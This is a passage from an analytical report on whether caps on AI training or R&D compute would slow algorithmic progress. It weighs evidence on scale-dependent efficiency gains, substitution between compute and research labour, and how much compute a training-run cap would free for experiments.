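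Barnett's catalogue covers only published innovations, so it leaves out closed laboratories. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often work at the largest scales and may have made innovations that needed much more compute. The catalogue also excludes post-training. Barnett thought in 2025 that post-training research probably needed less compute, but warned that this might change as developers spent more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

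However, Barnett's figures are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, and they might have needed less if they had economised. But economising risks underrating a good method. Prime Intellect found that its agents sometimes abandoned a promising optimiser before tuning its basic settings, and that one of them ended runs before the final phase of training, when a model's performance can still improve considerably.

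### The projection for 2028

Barnett's own trend lines are the strongest reason to doubt that the past is a guide to the future. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The computing power of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more.

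| Date of innovation | Number in the catalogue | Within 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | 15 | 12 | 1 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

A GPT-2-sized compute budget would have allowed most of the innovations before 2022 and none of those from 2024. The last row probably exaggerates the trend, because DeepSeek developed five of its eight innovations and had reason to test them on models close to the size it meant to release. Still, the overall figure of one half averages over years in which the same cap would have become steadily more restrictive.

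If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett projects that the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s. Among innovations that use more than negligible compute, the projected median is about 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at that level would block half of them. If a quarter of all innovations still needed almost no compute, as in the catalogue, the cap would block about three-eighths of the total. Barnett's conclusion that caps alone would not slow progress dramatically is therefore better supported for the years it covers than for a cap that begins in 2028.

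Another weakness of the projection is that it extends a trend in what researchers used while compute was becoming more plentiful. Barnett found that projects with more hardware also used more FLOP, so some of the growth may reflect larger compute budgets. Muon partly fits that explanation. The median innovation from 2024 used about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for more than 5,000 of the speedrun's original 45-minute runs. Muon's inventors discovered it that year in runs no larger than those. Moonshot then used about as much compute on Moonlight as the median project did. Much of the growth in compute use may therefore come from confirming ideas on models of the current size, and a lasting cap on training runs would stop that size from growing.

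## Whether efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run

The compute used to develop an innovation shows whether researchers could have found it under a cap, but not how much it would have helped them in the smaller training runs the cap allowed. A scale-dependent innovation would help much less in small runs than in large ones, but analysts usually report compute-equivalent gains as single numbers, which hides the difference.

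*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, treats the efficiency gain from a new algorithm as a function of training compute, f(C). The new algorithm needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the performance of a model trained with the old one on C FLOP. f(C) is constant for a scale-invariant innovation, but for a scale-dependent one it might be 3 at 10^18 FLOP and 30 at 10^22 FLOP. A reported gain therefore means little without the size of the training run.

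Scaling curves show why a gain might grow. Researchers often judge a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest falls as a power of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the unavoidable part at 1.9 and fitted one curve to modern transformers and another to LSTMs, the older networks that read text in order and carry a running memory forward:

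LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

On logarithmic axes both curves are straight lines, and the transformer's is steeper. The horizontal distance between them, which represents the compute saved, therefore grows with compute, whereas it would be constant if the lines were parallel. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C.

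| LSTM's training compute (C) | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain, f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.9 × 10^19 | 340 |

Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments. The others assume that both lines stay straight.

### Small gains from most innovations

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which innovations were responsible. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

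Most of the components made little difference. A newer activation function, the operation applied to each signal inside the network, gave an efficiency gain of 1.17x, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate during training gave less than 1.05x. A better way of encoding each word's position in the text gave 1.44x, and normalising signals before the attention step instead of after it gave 1.87x.

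The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, and by the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, gives a prediction that a modern transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the direct comparison gave 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so an engineer who used that test to judge the modern engine would overrate it.

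They then included other papers' estimates for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times too small to account for the 22,000.

### The widening gap between LSTMs and transformers

They propose that scale explains most of the shortfall. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the gap between the two widened from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target loss fell. They also trained a transformer with 2017 components. Its curve was almost as steep as the modern transformer's, with an exponent of 0.089 against 0.093, so the gains from later refinements seem to depend little on scale.

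Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier run in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla scaling laws and all the scale-invariant innovations together contribute further factors of 3.7 and 2.6, respectively. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, equivalent to efficiency growing 2.1-fold a year, though the first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, including 72% from the switch to transformers. Ho's figure is 6.5 times larger, and the difference might come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the slopes.

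The Chinchilla correction changed the recommended split of a compute budget between model size and amount of training text, but not the design of the model. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had published a rule under which a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla experiments of 2022 showed that both should grow roughly threefold. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens.

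The efficiency lost by following the wrong rule grows with the compute budget, because each increase moves the developer further from the right balance. By the formula in the paper's appendix, correcting the rule improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.4 at 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that nobody found the mistake for two years partly because it mattered little until runs became very large. Finding it also took many expensive runs.

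### How the choice of baseline changes the rate

Scale dependence also means that the yearly rate of progress depends on which baseline analysts use. Suppose developers keep the same transformer design and train it on more compute every year. Their models gain about 63% in efficiency a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, but they gain nothing compared with an ordinary transformer.

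*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar example, in which transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the size of 2018 training runs and 10N times as efficient at the size of 2025 runs. Ho and colleagues' method would then show a tenfold improvement over the seven years, or a factor of about 1.4 per year, even if nobody had invented anything since 2018.

The natural baseline for a government setting a cap is the best algorithm in use when the cap begins. Developers have already moved on from LSTMs and can't save that compute a second time. So even if efficiency improved threefold a year in the past, that rate could be a poor guide to how fast the cap must fall.

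Gundlach and colleagues probably understate how much the advantage of mixture-of-experts models depends on scale. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so they can have many parameters without computing with all of them. Gundlach and colleagues treat the advantage over an ordinary, or dense, transformer as a constant factor of 2, though they note that better ways of increasing the number of experts might be scale-dependent. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage grows with compute as a power law. They predicted a more than sevenfold advantage at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

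To check the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained such a model with 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens, and it matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. By the usual rule of thumb, the first run took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and the second about 3.7 × 10^22. This is better evidence than extrapolating from tiny models, although it confirms the gain at only one size, and some of the difference between 2 and 7 may come from a sparser design. It also shows how much of a scale-dependent gain can be available under a cap, since the efficient run would have been small enough to need no approval under the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted.

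### Sanderson's comparison of two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues, who expect progress to continue if compute is frozen, ran a smaller test of the same question. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one innovation at a time, and stopped every run after 50,000 steps. They counted how many steps each version took to reach the unmodified model's final loss. A version that needed half as many steps had a gain of 2.

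| Innovation | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three are what Sanderson and colleagues call compute-independent innovations, and together they gave the smaller model a gain of about 3.5. As they expected, FlashAttention barely changed the number of steps, because it does the same arithmetic faster, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some of the earlier words, and multi-query attention both made the smaller model worse and had little effect on the larger one.

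Multi-query attention is their clearest example of a benefit that appears only at scale, but it mostly helps after training. In the original tests, training took about as long as before, while the time to produce a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. This lowers the cost of running a model, but a developer limited only in training FLOP would gain little from it.

The experiment is weak evidence for a sharp division between the two kinds of innovation. The larger model is little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and training stopped before the roughly 600,000 steps of a full run. Neither of the innovations expected to do better at scale beat the unmodified model, and the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent ones fell by almost half in the larger model. That drop may be an effect of stopping early. If it is real, some innovations help less as models grow, and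 these would be most useful to developers under a tight cap.

Most of Sanderson and colleagues' case comes from published results, on which they largely agree with Gundlach and colleagues. They estimate the gain from the transformer at 20 to 50 times and from layer normalisation at 1.67 times. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, suggested in a newsletter for Epoch AI that compute-dependent innovations may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. The two groups mostly differ over whether the remaining gain is large enough to worry a regulator.

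### Using an innovation at full size

A cap could reduce the value of a known scale-dependent innovation, or it could stop researchers from noticing a new one. The first effect is easier to estimate.

Under a fixed cap, developers still get whatever efficiency gain an innovation provides at the permitted size of training run, and lose only the further gain it would have provided in larger runs.

The transformer would have been a large improvement even if runs had never grown, so the figure of 88% is not the share of progress that a cap would stop. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, tries to estimate how much of the gain depended on growing compute. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, it compares the actual growth in compute from 2017 to 2025 with a hypothetical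 world in which every run stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with growing compute, doubling about every 7 months. Without that growth, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is about half of the larger one, which would make the surviving share, s, about 0.5. Efficiency would have grown by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of 3.5. But almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to the transformer. In a decade without an invention of that importance, s would be much lower, at least for the kinds of progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The result also depends on the level at which compute is frozen, and 10^18 FLOP is far below any cap that governments are likely to choose.

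Lowering the cap makes new scale-dependent innovations less valuable, so governments would need a smaller further cut to offset each one. Suppose a new design's advantage over the transformer grows with compute at the same rate as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and reaches a 10-fold efficiency gain at 10^24 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24, governments would have to cut the limit to 10^23 to hold capability where it was. Under a cap of 10^22, the same design would give only about a 2.8-fold gain, and a cut to 3.6 × 10^21 would be enough.

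Cutting training compute also limits performance more when the curve is steeper. The fitted curves imply that a tenfold cut raises the reducible part of the loss by 17% for an LSTM and by 24% for a modern transformer.

Forethought concludes that a hard limit on training runs would work better than earlier estimates suggest, and that this weakens the case for banning research. That conclusion counts against Scher and colleagues' argument for research restrictions, which assumes that compute needs fall threefold a year. It counts less against their concern about sudden advances, because one invention as important as the transformer could still undermine the limit.

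Forethought also suggests that progress at constant compute might be faster than it was in the past, because each increase in the size of training runs may make new algorithms useful, and researchers need time to explore them. If governments froze training runs at today's frontier, developers would still have methods suited to 10^26 FLOP left to discover, since few people have had the chance to look for them. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would presumably leave less to find, because many more researchers have worked at that size.

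### Noticing an innovation in small runs

A cap also makes discovery harder, since a method that helps in large runs may look useless or harmful in small ones. Even a modest improvement can be hard to see, because researchers compare a barely tuned new method with an old one that others have tuned for years. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without the transformer. A careless first attempt at one might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better, but the improvement would still be obvious. At 10^16 FLOP, where the full advantage is about sevenfold, a careless attempt might well show no improvement.

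Of the two changes at the centre of Gundlach's account, the transformer was easier to discover, because its advantage was obvious almost at once. By Sanderson's estimates, the smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and translated at least as well as a rival system that took 7.7 × 10^19. A strict cap on training runs would have allowed that experiment, and developers would have lost only the increase in the transformer's advantage at larger scales. A cap would more plausibly have hidden the Chinchilla correction, which was worth almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP, but that correction contributes a factor of only 3.7 to the total gain of 3,360. In this history, at least, most of the gain that depended on scale came from an idea that researchers could recognise as useful without large training runs.

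Small experiments can also show that a gain will grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and could see that the transformer's curve was steeper. But they already knew which design to test. Someone choosing among hundreds of unproven ideas would have to measure a slope for each at several sizes, which would take much more compute in total.

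Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now call a run small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Runs of that size may reveal what matters at the frontier, but they are far larger than anything most researchers could afford a few years ago. A training-run cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit many of them, but a tight cap on total R&D compute might not. The strength of this argument depends partly on how well small runs can predict large ones.

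If governments later lifted the cap, developers could immediately apply innovations they had discovered but couldn't use at full scale to much larger training runs. The jump in capabilities that Calero fears would be larger for scale-dependent innovations than for others.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated from experiments on very small models. Epoch AI's Anson Ho notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so projecting them to the frontier means extrapolating across five or more orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the slopes become very large errors in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the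 total in every case, so the finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable than the estimate of how large the gain is.

Other researchers' experiments do not settle whether the slopes differ. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper curve than LSTMs, and a study of translation in which different mixtures of the two designs had nearly the same slope.

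The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might have improved faster with compute, and the gap would have widened less. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each design at 11 sizes. They also tried LSTMs with a second layer and with dropout, a common technique for preventing overfitting, but both did worse. They acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a full search at every size, and they mention as a warning that researchers long believed an older optimiser was far worse than Adam for training transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap by using smaller batches of data.

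There is more direct evidence that efficiency has improved a good deal at a small, fixed scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about a factor of 2.5 per year. This gain came after the switch to transformers, with the measured capability held constant. It is hard to reconcile with Gundlach's finding that four of the main refinements since 2017 together account for a factor of only 1.33.

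Part of the answer is that training time also falls when programmers make better use of the same chips, which does not reduce the number of FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a guess at the breakdown of a similar figure, the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. On those guesses, learning algorithms improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Better data contributed more, but Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate of its effect from other papers rather than testing it themselves.

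They also left out post-training, where there is even less evidence about scale. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to be scale-dependent, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before it can learn from its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much sooner than large ones. It acknowledges that nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain at different sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training. If Forethought is right, a cap well below the present frontier would weaken one of the main recent sources of progress, while a cap at the frontier would leave it largely intact because today's models are already large enough to benefit.

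These omissions matter more for the present than for the years up to 2023. Gundlach's total is 2.1 times a year, while Ho's best guess for current progress, including post-training, is 10 times a year. If both are right, the two scale-dependent changes would account for less than a third of the current rate on a logarithmic scale, even if they were still contributing as much as they did before 2023. Ho thinks scale dependence is plausibly one cause of fast progress but is reluctant to rely heavily on a single paper. He thinks better data more likely explains the progress made in the year before February 2026, because training compute was hardly growing and so developers can't have made that progress by applying an old innovation to larger runs.

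## How far researchers can make up for missing compute

A developer short of compute can add human or AI labour to choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Whether this would keep algorithmic progress going under a cap depends on how far labour can replace experiments.

### A formula for research output

Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

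yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms a company already has, K its experiment compute and L its research labour. F combines K and L into research effort. θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for people duplicating one another's work. When λ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only 1.4 times faster.

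A cap acts on K. If it halves research effort and λ is 1, the surviving share s starts at 0.5. How far effort falls when compute does depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which enters through F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can replace most of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one sets a ceiling on output. When σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

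Suppose a laboratory gives both inputs equal weight and loses nine-tenths of its experiment compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort left with the same researchers | Researchers needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 24% | No number is enough; effort never passes 50% |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough; effort stays at 10% |

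### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of compute and labour that will do the job, so that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with an elasticity of 1 will use ten times as much of it per employee. With an elasticity of 2.58 it will use about 380 times as much.

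This equation gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But a laboratory that trains larger models may also need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version. Its input is the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as experiment compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

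The two versions give different results because they use different prices for the same purchases. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Companies shift spending towards compute as it gets cheaper only if it can replace researchers. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so an experiment of near-frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that researchers could not replace it.

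If the first estimate is right, a cap on R&D compute would become much less effective as companies hired more researchers. In the example above, a laboratory could make up for a tenfold cut in compute with 2.5 times as many researchers, which would take little more than a year at OpenAI's recent rate of staff growth.

If the second is right, hiring would achieve nothing, but a cap would not necessarily slow research. A developer that cut the size of its experiments and its final training run tenfold could carry out as many near-frontier experiments as before, because its frontier would have moved down too. A training-run cap would even increase the number. For example, a developer that has 10^27 FLOP a year and uses 10^26 of it on a final run has enough left for nine experiments of that size. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, the same total would be enough for about a thousand runs at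 the limit. An elasticity of zero therefore supports a training-run cap only if runs below the limit fail to reveal important ideas.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report in The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, which would make compute and labour slight complements. Companies may also have bought compute because larger models earn more, regardless of what researchers cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and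 Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

### Estimates from spending and from practitioners

A simpler way to judge the effect of a modest compute cut is to look at company budgets. If a company spends its money efficiently, the last dollar spent on compute and the last dollar spent on staff add equally to research. Compute's share of research spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that the share is between 59% and 75% and use two-thirds.

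Company figures collected by Epoch AI fit that guess. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, so compute was 75% of the two combined. At Z.ai, another Chinese developer, compute's share was 72% in the first half of the year. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on everything except R&D compute and serving its models, so compute's share was 59%. These staff costs include people who do no research, so compute's share of research spending is probably higher.

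If compute's share is two-thirds, cutting compute tenfold divides research effort by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. On these figures, compute accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in the company's research effort.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) arrives at a similar range. It uses a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour has between 12% and 35% of the weight. Doubling both labour and compute may less than double the pace of progress. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the model for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, calls its inputs educated guesses drawn from other models and from asking around.

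Some forecasters who have informally asked AI researchers about this expect a smaller effect. They suggest that with a tenth of the compute, researchers would be about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted, and that with ten times more, they would be about 2.5 times faster. By that estimate, cutting compute to a fifth would roughly halve the rate of progress.

| Basis | Exponent on compute | Slowdown from a fivefold cut | Slowdown from a tenfold cut | Surviving share after a tenfold cut |
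|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal polling | 0.4 | 1.9 times | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
| Ho and Whitfill, if λ is 1 | 0.67 | 2.9 times | 4.6 times | 0.22 |
| METR | 0.52 to 0.88 | 2.3 to 4.1 times | 3.3 to 7.6 times | 0.13 to 0.30 |

Duplicated work could explain much of the gap between the first two rows. If λ is 0.6, an exponent of 0.67 on research effort becomes an exponent of 0.4 on progress. All these figures describe the first effect of a cut on a fixed group of human researchers. They are of little use for predicting the effect of much deeper cuts, because a company's present budget shows only what compute is worth to it now. Ho and Whitfill would rather give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see what each group discovers, but they report no such trial.

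### Reasons to expect easier substitution

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), asks how fast AI could improve if compute stayed fixed while research labour became abundant. The answer depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. Estimates for labour and physical capital in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, with American manufacturing at 0.7. Davidson expects the figure for labour and compute in AI research to fall between about 0.83 and 1.

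Studies of a single year tend to find that a shortage of capital holds workers back, but over longer periods firms can reorganise and develop methods that suit the inputs they have. Most studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

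Research can also advance by several routes, such as better-designed experiments or better software around a finished model, and a laboratory can make progress if just one of them uses little compute. Davidson's point that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though few runs are near the frontier, is also a good objection to an elasticity of zero. The world has enough compute for fewer such runs than it did ten years ago, because the compute used in each frontier run grew faster than the total supply. Still, an experiment that uses a thousandth of a laboratory's compute today may take more FLOP than a frontier run did then.

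Davidson's remaining argument is that an elasticity of about 0.7 implies too low a ceiling on the pace of progress. With equal weights, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times faster than it is now, and Davidson finds any ceiling below ten implausible. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less sure, guessing that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times faster, a range that includes the sixfold ceiling Davidson rejects.

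Even Davidson's figures imply that a cap would have a large immediate effect. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1, a tenfold cut in experiment compute would reduce research effort to 28% to 32% of its previous level. Reversing that loss would take 10 to about 80 times as much labour. No company could hire that many capable people, so the argument for easy substitution depends on AI systems supplying the labour.

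### When AI systems do the research

AI researchers also need compute. Whitfill and Wu express this by writing research labour as

L = H + A × K_inf / c,

where H is human labour, K_inf is inference compute and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the start. As algorithms improve, A rises and the same chips run more researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the same assumption, holding experiment compute constant while AI labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software.

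A cap on training runs doesn't limit inference compute, so a developer could run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. Under a hardware cap, or an R&D compute cap that counted inference for research, the developer would have to divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments. The forecasters who expect a fivefold cut in compute to slow human researchers about twofold expect a slowdown of about 3.5-fold when AI systems do all the research, because the laboratory could then run fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments.

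This competition for chips has already begun. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which the paper describes as an overestimate. In an April 2026 comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models released in 2025.

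More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. METR (2026) estimated the budget above which people are more cost-effective than AI agents at speeding up training in the NanoGPT contest. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary agent runs, it put that budget between $0 and $3,000. A further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, so the agents were more cost-effective for about one such improvement at most. Newer models may well do better, but in July AI agents were a poor substitute for people once the easy improvements had been made.

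Tasks that only people can do would limit the gain from AI labour even if inference were free. In Kwa's model, if AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest and total labour rises by a factor of 1/(1−f). Tadepalli lets tasks substitute for one another to some extent, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which gives a higher ceiling of 1/(1−f)^2.56.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Highest multiple of human labour, Kwa | Highest multiple, Tadepalli |
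|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |

Kwa guessed that the share was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. If a cap had held AI at that level of capability, labour would have fallen well short of the 10- to 80-fold increase needed to offset a tenfold cut in experiment compute. At a share of 90%, AI labour might be enough. So the later governments act, the more easily developers could replace lost experiments with AI labour, provided they could keep using the models they already had. The current share is not public. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals.

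Recent models of self-improvement mostly ask whether progress could accelerate with compute fixed, and they treat experiments very differently. Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, but leaves out any shortage of experiment compute, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of a cap that created one. Ho and Whitfill, who account for such a shortage, calculate that holding experiment compute constant cuts the returns to research by a factor of three, which puts all their central estimates below the level at which progress would speed itself up. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), further automation of coding likewise matters less and less as experiment compute runs short.

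*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress would accelerate without more compute or staff only if each one-point rise in a model's score on Epoch AI's capability scale made research at least 15% more productive. If Anthropic's fourfold figure is right, the gain since early 2025 has been about 9% per point. At that rate, AI's help with research would soften the effect of a cap, but progress would still slow over time. However, the gain per point seems to be rising.

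### How much compute a training-run cap would free

Under a cap on training runs, a developer could run experiments with the compute it no longer used for its largest runs. If research compute is only a third of training compute, as Whitfill and Wu assume, training takes 75% of the total, and moving all of that to experiments would quadruple the compute available for them.

Better evidence puts the share much lower. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of training released models with their developers' total spending on R&D compute.

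| Developer and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training | Extra compute for experiments if final training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 11% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 14% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 29% |

MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess. They count only the final training of released models, while The Information's "training" category may also include trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. That would explain why the two figures for OpenAI in the same year differ so much. Denain and Wu's narrower definition is the relevant one for a developer deciding what to do with the compute from a forbidden final run.

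Final training's share of spending can differ from its share of FLOP. Chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers fix bugs or wait between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer operations. If final training took a tenth of the spending and experiments used chips half as efficiently, final training would use about 18% of the FLOP. Chips moved from final training to experiments would lose some of their efficiency, so the share of spending is the better guide to how much extra research they would support.

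If research speed scales with experiment compute to the power of 0.4 to 0.67, an 11% to 29% increase in that compute would make research only about 4% to 19% faster. The cap would also force developers to split any experiments above the limit into smaller ones, and the gain would disappear if developers learned less from the smaller experiments.

A hardware cap would not free any compute in this way, but a developer could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on serving its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Moving all of that to research would have increased its R&D compute by about two-thirds, but it would have cost the company nearly all of its revenue.

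## Replacing large experiments with small ones: the comparison with nuclear test bans

A developer with little compute has to judge most new ideas from small experiments. A limit on R&D compute slows research less when small experiments predict the results of large ones well. Nuclear weapon designers have worked under a similar restriction since the 1990s, when most nuclear powers stopped conducting nuclear test explosions.

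### Predicting a large training run

Developers predict large runs with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of small ones. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The developer trains small models of several sizes, estimates the other values from the results, and calculates a large model's loss before training it.

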